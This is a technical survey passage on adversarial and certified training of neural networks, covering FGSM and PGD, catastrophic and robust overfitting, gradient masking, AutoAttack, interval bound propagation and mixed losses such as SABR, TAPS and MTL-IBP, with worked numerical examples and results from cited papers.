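FGSM computes the slope of the loss once, at the original image, and changes every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear across the whole region, this would be the exact worst case. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the slope after each one. An epoch of FGSM training takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs, whereas PGD training needs an extra gradient calculation for every step of the attack.

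A toy example shows what a single step can miss. Suppose that only one pixel can change, by an amount d between −1 and 1 in units of ε, and that the margin is 1 − 1.5d. The margin falls as d rises, so FGSM jumps to d = 1, where the margin is −0.5, and has found a counterexample. Training must now raise the margin at d = 1. Two ways of doing so are:

- Flatten the slope, giving 1 − 0.5d. The margin is then at least 0.5 everywhere.
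- Make the slope steeper and bend it back up, giving 1 − 3d + 5·ReLU(d − 0.5). The margin at d = 1 is again 0.5, but at d = 0.5 it is −0.5.

FGSM jumps to d = 1 on both networks and gets the same loss, so training against it doesn't favor the robust one. PGD with steps of 0.25 finds the failure in the bent network after two steps.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Real networks do something very similar. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255 and tested them against a much stronger attack than any used in training, PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts:

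| Attack used in training | Correct on unaltered images | Accuracy against PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

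This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. The networks scoring 0.00% had been fairly robust earlier in training, then lost all their robustness very quickly. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) followed one such run. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who tested only against FGSM would have concluded that the network had become twice as robust. Before the collapse, FGSM had been a good checker, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss.

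Wong and colleagues suspected a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network never learns from smaller changes, and a random start would fix that. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but forcing every change to its full size at the end. The resulting network scored 50.64% against PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety isn't what matters. (The toy example is misleading here. One pixel has only two extreme settings, but an image has 2 to the power 3,072 combinations of them, and an iterative search can find a bad one that FGSM misses.)

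The random start seems to help mainly by making the average change smaller, which keeps FGSM closer to the range where its linear approximation is accurate. Shortening the FGSM step to 7/255 without a random start worked about as well, reaching 45.35% accuracy compared with 45.60% for the random start, both with early stopping. The random start raised the largest workable radius only from 6/255 to 9/255, and accuracy fell to zero again at 10/255.

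### What changes inside the network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how straight the loss is near an image by comparing its slope there with its slope at a random point nearby. The measure is 1 if the slopes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. At the collapse, the measure fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the network had become like the bent version in the toy example. They reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the measure from 0.08 to 0.71.

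They then added a penalty for unequal slopes, GradAlign, which prevented the collapse at every radius they tried but made training about three times slower. It may not always work. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs with GradAlign in its own set-up at a radius of 16/255, and all three collapsed.

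Zhao and colleagues have a more specific explanation for the high FGSM scores. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its noise, so the noise can reveal the label. They argue that the network learns to read the class from the noise, much as a network with a backdoor responds to a hidden trigger. One result fits this explanation very well. After the collapse, a CIFAR-100 network was more accurate on test images attacked with FGSM (47.41%) than on unaltered ones (39.40%).

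To test the idea, they tracked the average noise pattern for each class and added a loss term that pushed new patterns away from that average. With this term, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD was 33.99% instead of 0.00%. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because several quite different changes also prevent the collapse, including one from the same paper that penalizes unusually large weights. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers another description, in which the network forgets almost all the features that several classes share. These accounts may all describe the same event.

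It is less clear why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a moving average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Along a straight line from the average weights to the collapsed ones, accuracy against PGD lost 69–77% of its value, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so it does almost nothing to push the weights back.

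Pan concludes that the weights reach the collapse more or less by chance. That seems doubtful for plain FGSM training, since doubling accuracy against the training attack should lower the training loss considerably. Pan trained the networks with heavy label smoothing, which discourages confident answers and compresses differences in loss, so it may have hidden part of this drop. Pan also accepts that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction.

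### Keeping a second checker

Most of this work periodically runs a stronger attack and keeps its result out of the loss. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. Pan ran ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images and, if accuracy was more than 8 percentage points below its best, reset the weights to their moving average. An improved single-step method collapsed in two of four runs without this check and in none of four runs with it, but the check triggered a reset in only one of those four, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

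The second checker must be strong enough to detect the collapse. In Pan's experiments, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, so a three-step check would have shown an improvement. Even ten steps were too few for one of Pan's networks, which still scored high on the held-out images even though it had lost its robustness on the test set.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still calls catastrophic overfitting a central obstacle to fast adversarial training. *SORA* (2026) sorts the fixes by strategy, such as adding noise to the attack or adapting its step size. The best of them now work well at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the shape of the FGSM step. With noise and a consistency term added, its method reaches 49.62% accuracy against AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks described below. Pan's guarded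 method reaches 50.45%, about the same as the best PGD-trained network in that comparison.

### Robust overfitting is a different problem

Networks trained with PGD also overfit, but in a more familiar way. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ten-step PGD and tested it with the same attack. Its error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. The network was memorising how to resist the attack on its training images, which helped less and less on new ones. Error on unaltered test images barely changed, so measuring only ordinary accuracy would have missed the problem.

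The two failures show up in different tests. A stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting, because the network has adapted to the weak attack used in training. Robust overfitting shows up only on images the network hasn't trained on, because the network does resist attacks on its training images. A network can also have one failure without the other. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM, using a step short enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, the error on attacked test images still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

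A better attack would therefore not prevent robust overfitting, and a sound verifier might not either, since its proofs would still cover only the training images. Stopping early worked about as well as anything else Rice and colleagues tried. With early stopping, ordinary PGD training matched newer methods that had seemed to beat it. The published results for those methods had also come from early stopping.

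### Gradient masking

PGD can also fail as a checker, because it depends on the slope of the loss. With gradient masking, counterexamples exist but the slope doesn't help an attacker find them. FGSM training can cause this by accident, and a designer can build it in, knowingly or not.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can make a PGD attack fail without making the network any more robust. Scores of 2 and 1 become 2,000 and 1,000, and the prediction stays the same for every input. But the usual loss first turns scores into probabilities, and the correct class now gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The computed slope is then zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input.

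Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The designers of all nine claimed resistance to attackers with full knowledge of the network, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the limits on the attacker set in the original papers. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for those six, not counting any adversarial training used alongside them.

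Each kind of masking needed its own attack:

- Some defences cleaned up the image with a step that has no usable slope. The attack ran the real step forwards, but used a smooth substitute for it when computing slopes.
- Others altered the image at random before classifying it. Here the attack averaged the slope over many random alterations.
- A few passed the image through a long chain of computations, which made the slope vanish or explode. The attack rewrote the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the chain.

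Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient masking. For instance, a defence may be masking gradients if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if random guessing finds counterexamples that PGD misses, or if an attack with no size limit sometimes fails. They said the list didn't cover every case, but researchers began to assume that a defence with none of these signs was free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against assuming this for defences that add random noise, because the list is incomplete.

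### Why PGD training mostly held up

Two defences did not rely on masking. Plain PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255, and the results of the new attacks were consistent with the original claims about it. A variant of adversarial training kept 15% at half that radius.

The likely reason is that PGD is much harder to fool than FGSM. A bend in the loss that defeats FGSM's one long step will usually show up when PGD recomputes the slope, and random starts send PGD along a different path each time. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which established PGD training, found that PGD runs from many starting points ended at similar losses, and argued from this that a network robust to PGD should be robust to every attack that relies on slopes.

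This argument rests on experience, not proof, but exact verification supports it for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained two handwritten-digit classifiers, one with PGD and one with FGSM from a random start. At a radius of 0.1, PGD attacks left accuracies of 97.66% and 97.53%, while an exact verifier proved accuracies of 96.7% and 96.8%, so the attacks missed failures on less than 1% of the images. Both networks were trained at a radius of 0.3, but exact verification would have taken too long at that radius or for larger networks.

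More attack steps reduce the risk but don't remove it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with two-step PGD also collapses at larger radii, and Zhou and colleagues built networks with counterexamples that standard attacks miss.

### AutoAttack

A researcher who proposes a defence usually also chooses the attack that tests it, and a badly tuned attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposes a test that needs no tuning. It traces many of PGD's failures to the attack's fixed step size and loss function, and changes both.

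Their version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if too few recent steps have raised the loss, then continues from the best point so far. For the loss, they use

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct class. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, this is −1/2. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 still gives −1/2, so that trick no longer works. Across 43 networks, the most successful of six versions of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the usual loss, and the new search with the new loss left 48.53%.

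AutoAttack combines two older attacks with two versions of this search, one for each loss. Of the older attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the drop was over 10% for 13 classifiers. They recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences.

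### Can a verifier's bound prevent the collapse?

In the toy example, FGSM gives the same result for both repaired networks, but interval bounds differ between them. For d between −1 and 1, the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 for the flat network and −2 for the bent one. Adding even a loose bound to the loss would therefore favour the flat network.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works in practice. Two of its losses, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, blend the loss at the attacked image with the loss computed from IBP bounds. A third, ForwAbs, takes less compute and adds a penalty for a rough estimate of how wide the bounds are. Combined with FGSM on CIFAR-10, each of the three could prevent the collapse at both 8/255 and 24/255. Networks trained with FGSM alone at 24/255 had no robustness left by the third epoch.

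They also used a stronger single-step attack, N-FGSM, which adds a lot of random noise first. The table gives accuracy against AutoAttack for a seven-layer network after a long training run, averaged over five runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
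| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP bounds only, no attack | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

Training on IBP bounds alone can't overfit an attack because it doesn't use one. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 24/255, it produced networks that resisted attacks better than those from ten-step PGD training, which is designed for that purpose. IBP also proved 16.56% of the test images robust, and these included nearly every image that survived AutoAttack. At 16/255 the lead over PGD training was within the margin of error, and at 8/255 IBP training was far behind.

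The results were worse on harder data and deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, PGD training still performed better. With an 18-layer network, the bound-based losses prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 but greatly reduced robustness at radii below 24/255. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, MTL-IBP seemed to cause a collapse at 12/255, where N-FGSM alone caused none. Choosing settings to maximize the AutoAttack score also considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

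A bound can help even when it is too loose to prove anything. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, ForwAbs more than doubled the average accuracy of N-FGSM, yet IBP could not prove the finished networks robust on any test image.

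## How does certified training turn the verifier's bound into a loss?

A verifier's bound depends on the network's weights. If every step of the calculation has a usable slope, we can compute how each weight affects the bound and adjust the weights to improve it, as with an ordinary loss. Certified training repeats this for every batch of images, so the bound has to be quick to compute. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, used interval bound propagation (IBP), which takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

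### From intervals to a loss

IBP can store each interval as a centre c and a radius r. A linear layer, which turns its input x into Wx + b, changes them as follows:

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r.

|W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because each input can move up or down, so a weight of −2 widens the interval as much as a weight of 2. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval, and [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

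At the last layer, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. The worst-case scores combine the lowest score of the correct class with the highest score of every other class. Putting these into the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, gives

L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)), summed over the wrong classes i,

where m_i is the lower bound on the correct class's lead over class i. No input in the region can have a higher loss than this. If every m_i is positive, IBP has also proved the image robust.

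Gowal and colleagues improve the bound by subtracting the scores before bounding them. The last layer is linear, so the difference between two scores is also a linear function of the last hidden layer, and anything the scores have in common cancels out.

### A two-layer example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), score A = h₁ + h₂, score B = 2h₂.

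The training input is (0, 1), the correct class is A, and ε is 0.25.

1. The input has centre (0, 1) and radius (0.25, 0.25).
2. Before ReLU, the hidden neurons have centres 2 and 1 and radii 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Their intervals are [1.25, 2.75] and [0.5, 1.5].
3. Both intervals are above zero, so ReLU leaves them alone.
4. Score A is at least 1.75 and score B is at most 3, which gives a margin of at least −1.25.
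5. Subtracting first gives a margin of h₁ − h₂, which is at least 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25.

The better bound gives a loss of ln(1 + e^0.25), or about 0.826. The network is in fact robust on this region. Both neurons are always on, so the margin is (x₁ + 2x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₂, which is never below 0.75. IBP does not prove this because it allows x₁ to be low in one neuron and high in the other at the same time.

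Now let training change the four first-layer weights, writing h₁ = ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂) and h₂ = ReLU(cx₁ + dx₂). Near their current values, the bound on the margin is

0.75b − 0.25a − 0.25c − 1.25d.

Gradient descent therefore raises b and lowers the other three, each in proportion to its effect. With a learning rate of about 0.356, one step gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights a, b, c, d | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.95, 2.15, 0.95, 0.75 |
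| IBP bound on the margin | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| True worst margin | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Gap between them | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Loss | 0.826 | 0.598 |

IBP can now prove the network robust on this region. The bound rose by 0.45, of which 0.30 is a real gain in robustness. The other 0.15 comes from a tighter bound, partly because the step reduced the weights on x₁. Those weights cancelled out of the margin but widened the intervals. The loss rewards both kinds of improvement equally.

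### Earlier certificates

Two methods from about the same time showed that networks could be trained on a bound, and both used tighter relaxations than IBP. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) starts from the estimate behind FGSM, the one-step attack. Under this estimate, a wrong class can gain at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes at the original image. The paper replaces that sum with the largest such sum anywhere in the region, which turns the estimate into a real bound.

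In a network with one hidden layer, the slopes depend only on which hidden neurons are on. Raghunathan and colleagues let every neuron switch on or off freely, even in combinations that no input can produce. Finding the worst combination is still too hard, so they relaxed the problem to a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that standard software can solve. The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution for each pair of classes works for the whole dataset.

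Solving even one such program at every update would be slow. The method instead uses duality, which pairs the maximisation problem with a minimisation problem in which every candidate answer gives a valid upper bound, so training can keep a rough candidate and improve it along with the weights. The slowest part of each update is then finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The resulting digit classifier had a 4.2% error on unaltered images and a certified error of at most 35% under any attack at a radius of 0.1.

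Training against an attack can drift towards networks that defeat that attack. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that training on an upper bound has the opposite effect. A loose bound overstates the loss, so training tends to avoid networks for which the bound is loose.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter applied duality to deeper ReLU networks. With the straight-line relaxation of ReLU, the search for the worst margin becomes a linear program. The earlier toy margin m = 0.75 + ReLU(x) − x, for x between −1 and 1, shows how the dual helps. If the lower line has slope λ, then

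m ≥ 0.75 − (1 − λ)x ≥ λ − 0.25.

Solving the program exactly would find the best slope, 1, but any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. As Gowal and colleagues explain, Wong and Kolter could therefore fix the dual solution in advance instead of solving the program. Their formula sets the slope λ to 0.5 here, which gives a bound of 0.25, enough for a proof.

Methods of this kind can still make training hundreds of times slower, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*.

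### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in CROWN-IBP. A forward pass uses plain IBP to find an interval for every hidden neuron, and these intervals determine the two straight lines that replace each unstable ReLU. A backward pass then starts from the margin and substitutes these lines layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the input. The lowest value of that function over the region is easy to compute.

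In the two-layer example, the forward pass shows that both neurons are always on. The backward pass subtracts the x₁ terms before taking a worst case, so the margin is x₂ and the bound is exactly 0.75. CROWN-IBP runs a backward pass only for the outputs. Ordinary CROWN, the verification method it borrows from, also runs one for the hidden neurons, which takes much more computation. A later version of CROWN-IBP, which Mao and colleagues use in their benchmark, bounds the loss directly instead of each class's margin, so the computation no longer grows with the number of classes.

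The tighter bound mainly helps at the start. As De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, describe the schedule, training may use

β·(CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β)·(IBP bound),

and lower β steadily from 1 to 0, so the network finishes on plain IBP. It seems odd to give up the better bound, but tighter bounds often train worse networks.

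### Why the radius starts at zero

In the two-layer example, the true worst margin is 1 − ε and the IBP bound is 1 − 5ε, so the gap between them is 4ε. In a deep network the gap can be very large, because every layer multiplies the radius again. Zhang and colleagues report that training on IBP alone often diverges.

Most methods therefore start with ε at zero, where the loss is the ordinary one, and raise it gradually. This lets the network learn to classify first and then learn to keep its intervals narrow as ε grows. Gowal and colleagues also mix in the loss on the unaltered image, lowering its share from 100% to 50% during training.

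Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced much of the problem to the random weights at the start of training. If a layer has n inputs per neuron, it multiplies the average interval width by

(n/2) × (average absolute weight),

where the factor of a half comes from ReLU, which on average cuts off half the interval. A common way of choosing initial weights, Xavier initialisation, makes this factor √n/4. For a layer with 32,768 inputs per neuron, that is about 45. Xavier initialisation keeps ordinary signals at a stable size, because positive and negative weights partly cancel. Interval radii have no such cancellation.

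Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, so the factor is exactly 1 and the intervals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer.

"Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup" also identifies a problem with inactive neurons. A neuron that is off for every input in the region has the interval [0, 0] after ReLU, so it adds no width to the intervals in later layers. Training can therefore improve the bound by switching neurons off, but if it switches off too many, the network has too little capacity left to classify well. The paper's method reduces this problem with batch normalisation, which recentres each layer's values, and with warm-up penalties for wide intervals and for an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. The method needed 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, whereas an earlier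 CROWN-IBP schedule took 2,000, including 900 of warm-up.

### SABR: intervals around an attack

Even with a good start, IBP overstates the worst case so much that training gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy to keep the intervals narrow. Newer methods combine IBP with an attack, which errs in the other direction. SABR, from Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, computes intervals for only a small part of the allowed region:

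1. Choose a fraction λ of the radius.
2. Run PGD to find a bad input.
3. Centre a box of radius λε on that input, shifting it if necessary so that it stays inside the allowed region.
4. Run IBP on this small box and use the resulting bound in the loss.

In the original two-layer network with λ = 0.2, the small box has a radius of 0.05. The attack moves x₂ down to 0.75, and step 3 shifts the centre to 0.8 so that the box fits inside the region. If x₁ stays at 0, IBP gives a margin of at least 1.45 − 0.9 = 0.55. This is much closer to the true worst margin of 0.75 than the −0.25 that IBP gives for the whole region.

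Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers in their networks multiply the box's radius by between 10 and 100. ReLU then reduces the radius, and does so more effectively for small boxes, because most neurons in these networks are off and only a large change can switch many of them on. Müller and colleagues also prove that, when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, shrinking the radius before ReLU shrinks the average radius after it more than proportionally.

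### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which divides the network instead of the input region. IBP carries the whole region through the first layers, which gives a box of possible hidden values. PGD then searches this box for values that make the remaining layers fail. The box can lead to an overestimate of the worst-case loss because it contains values that no input produces, but PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which partly cancels this error. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class, because the point with the highest overall loss may not be the worst one for any particular class.

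Training the first layers requires knowing how the attack's point would move if the edges of the box moved, and PGD doesn't provide this. Mao and colleagues use a rule for each hidden value, which they call the gradient connector. A point exactly on an edge of the interval moves fully with that edge. This movement falls linearly to zero at the middle of the interval, so a point a quarter of the way across moves half as far as the nearer edge.

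The final loss is L_TAPS × L_IBP. The IBP factor is meant to make the easier images simple to verify, while the TAPS factor handles images for which IBP's bounds are too loose. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole region.

### MTL-IBP: a weighted average

MTL-IBP, one of three losses proposed by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, is much simpler:

L = (1 − τ)L_PGD + τL_IBP.

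L_PGD is the loss at the attacked image, and τ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In the original two-layer example, L_PGD is 0.387 and L_IBP is 0.826, so τ = 0.1 gives a combined loss of 0.431. CC-IBP, a related method, averages the margins before computing the loss. The weighted average margin is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.65, which gives a loss of 0.420.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if changing a single parameter moves the loss continuously from the attack's loss to the verifier's. Their two averages are expressive, and so is SABR, with λ as the parameter. They argue that being able to choose a point between the two matters more than the exact formula. All three of their losses matched or beat the more complicated methods of the time.

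The usual explanation for the success of these losses, that they estimate the true worst-case loss more accurately, is probably incomplete. Mao and colleagues measured how far each method's loss was from the true worst-case loss on a small network. SABR's average error was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced it by another factor of five, while the networks' accuracy also improved. But when De Palma and colleagues varied the settings of SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, the setting with the most accurate estimate did not always give the best network.

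### Where the certificate comes from

The training losses of IBP and CROWN-IBP are sound, meaning that the true worst-case loss can never exceed them, but those of SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are not. SABR can miss the same failure that FGSM missed in the bent network, whose margin is 1 − 3d + 5·ReLU(d − 0.5). If the attack jumps to d = 1 and λ is 0.02, SABR's box runs from 0.96 to 1, and IBP gives a margin of at least 0.3 over that box. The loss is then computed as if the network were robust, although the margin is −0.5 at d = 0.5. PGD finds this failure but can miss others.

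For this reason, a low training loss proves nothing with these methods. The certificate comes from a separate verifier, which checks the finished network on each test image, usually with branch and bound. If the loss missed a failure, a sound verifier won't certify the network on that image, so the mistake can only lower certified accuracy. Networks trained with IBP need a final check too, because their training loss covers only regions around the training images.

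The final verifier also makes the mixed losses practical. Their networks have looser intervals than IBP-trained ones, so IBP alone often cannot verify them, but branch and bound can. Mao and colleagues allowed it up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 64.41% certified accuracy, compared with 55.99% for IBP.

### Controllers: training on boxes of states

ART, described earlier, trains on bounds over boxes of inputs and splits the boxes with the largest loss. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, apply a similar idea to controllers, which have to satisfy their stability condition at every state in a large box. Their method, CT-BaB, trains the controller together with a Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity that must fall at every step:

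1. Divide the box of states into a grid of smaller boxes.
2. For each small box, compute an upper bound on how badly any state in it violates the condition. Positive bounds add to the loss.
3. After each epoch, split every box whose bound is still positive into two halves. Try each state variable and keep the split with the lowest loss.
4. After training, pass the network to α,β-CROWN, which continues splitting where necessary.

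The bounds come from linear relaxations like those in CROWN. Li and colleagues point out that every step of this calculation is differentiable, so the verifier's method can serve as a training loss.

In the earlier one-variable system, for example, the controller halves any state between 0.5 and 1, and V(x) = |x| must fall by at least 10% at each step. Interval bounds put the next value of V at no more than 0.5 and 0.9 times the current value at no less than 0.45, so the condition appears to be violated by up to 0.05. Splitting the box at 0.75 changes that difference to −0.075 for the lower half and −0.175 for the upper half, so both halves pass.

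CT-BaB adds two more terms to the loss. One uses PGD to find and reduce actual violations, so the method still uses counterexamples. The other adds a penalty if too few randomly sampled states have V below a threshold ρ. The condition applies only to states below that threshold, so without the penalty, training could satisfy it by making V large almost everywhere. The proof would then succeed but guarantee stability for almost no states.

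The table compares CT-BaB with the best previous method, which trained on counterexamples. Region size is the volume of states that the final proof covers. In the last row, the controller receives only sensor readings and must estimate the state.

| System | Counterexample training: verification time | Region size | CT-BaB: verification from scratch | CT-BaB: starting from the training boxes | Region size |
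|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 33 s | 239.04 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505.4 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 34 s | 10.53 | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 14.03 |
| 2D quadrotor | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.39 |
| 2D quadrotor, sensors only | 8.9 h | 0.0000000067 | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 0.0000011 |

CT-BaB was faster in the first three rows even when the verifier started from scratch. The larger speed-ups that Shi and colleagues emphasise, 80 times and 11 times for the two quadrotors, depend on giving the verifier the boxes from training. This is legitimate, since the verifier still has to prove every box, but much of the saving comes from reusing work rather than from a network that is easier to verify. Without those boxes, verification of the last system hit the 12-hour limit, although the region to be verified was also much larger.

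Comparing volumes also exaggerates the difference between the regions. The last system has eight state variables, so a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The larger region still covers only about 0.1% of the box of states used in training. The two methods also encourage large regions in different ways, so the bounds may not explain the whole difference in size.

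Training on boxes takes a lot of data. The third system began with 46,336 boxes and finished with about 29 million, of which 95.6% passed without further splitting. Training on boxes often took longer than training on counterexamples, though for the largest system the total time, including verification, was lower. All the systems had eight state variables or fewer, and Shi and colleagues expect difficulty with many more because the method splits the input space.

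### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Adversarially trained image classifiers are usually more accurate than certified ones, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Two methods from 2026 are designed to transfer some of that accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher is a PGD-trained network with the same design as the student.

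De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, the values just before the last layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a second term to the CC-IBP loss. This term takes the student's features at the attacked image, widens them into intervals using a share of the IBP bounds, and penalises the largest squared distance from the teacher's features for the unaltered image. The student therefore has to stay close to the teacher across a range of values.

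On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, average accuracy on unaltered images rose from 79.83% to 81.59% over six runs, and certified accuracy rose from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only accuracy on unaltered images clearly improved. In one comparison at 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. A teacher can therefore help train a certifiable student even when the verifier certifies almost none of the teacher's own predictions. The teacher does need to be robust to attacks, since ordinary networks made worse teachers.

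AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, has the student imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead. Its loss is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on the unaltered image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α·L_IBP.

KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The formula resembles MTL-IBP, with the teacher's probabilities replacing the correct label in the attack term. This gives the student a finite target. For example, if the teacher assigns 80% to one class and 20% to another, the target difference between the student's scores for those classes is ln 4, about 1.39. Ordinary adversarial training rewards a larger margin however large it already is. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and so easier to combine with IBP.

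Melis and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 5.40 percentage points higher with AD-CERT than with CC-Dist, but they compare against their own rerun of CC-Dist. That rerun reached 59.80% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, whereas De Palma had reported 64.60%. It used a different teacher and the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning could reduce the gap. Compared with De Palma's published results, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is higher by about half a percentage point or less on each of the three shared benchmarks, and its accuracy on unaltered images is lower on all three.

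The weight on the IBP term, α, can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering α kept improving accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy also improved at first, then fell sharply once the IBP term was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

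## Does the network become robust, or only easier for its own verifier to certify?

A certificate depends on how a network calculates its output as well as on what the output is. Take a network whose margin is

m = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The two ReLU terms cancel, so the margin is 0.5 for every input. But IBP bounds each term separately, placing both in [0, 1], so it bounds the margin by [−0.5, 1.5] and cannot prove that it is positive. IBP can certify a network that outputs 0.5 directly, even though the two networks compute the same function and are therefore equally robust.

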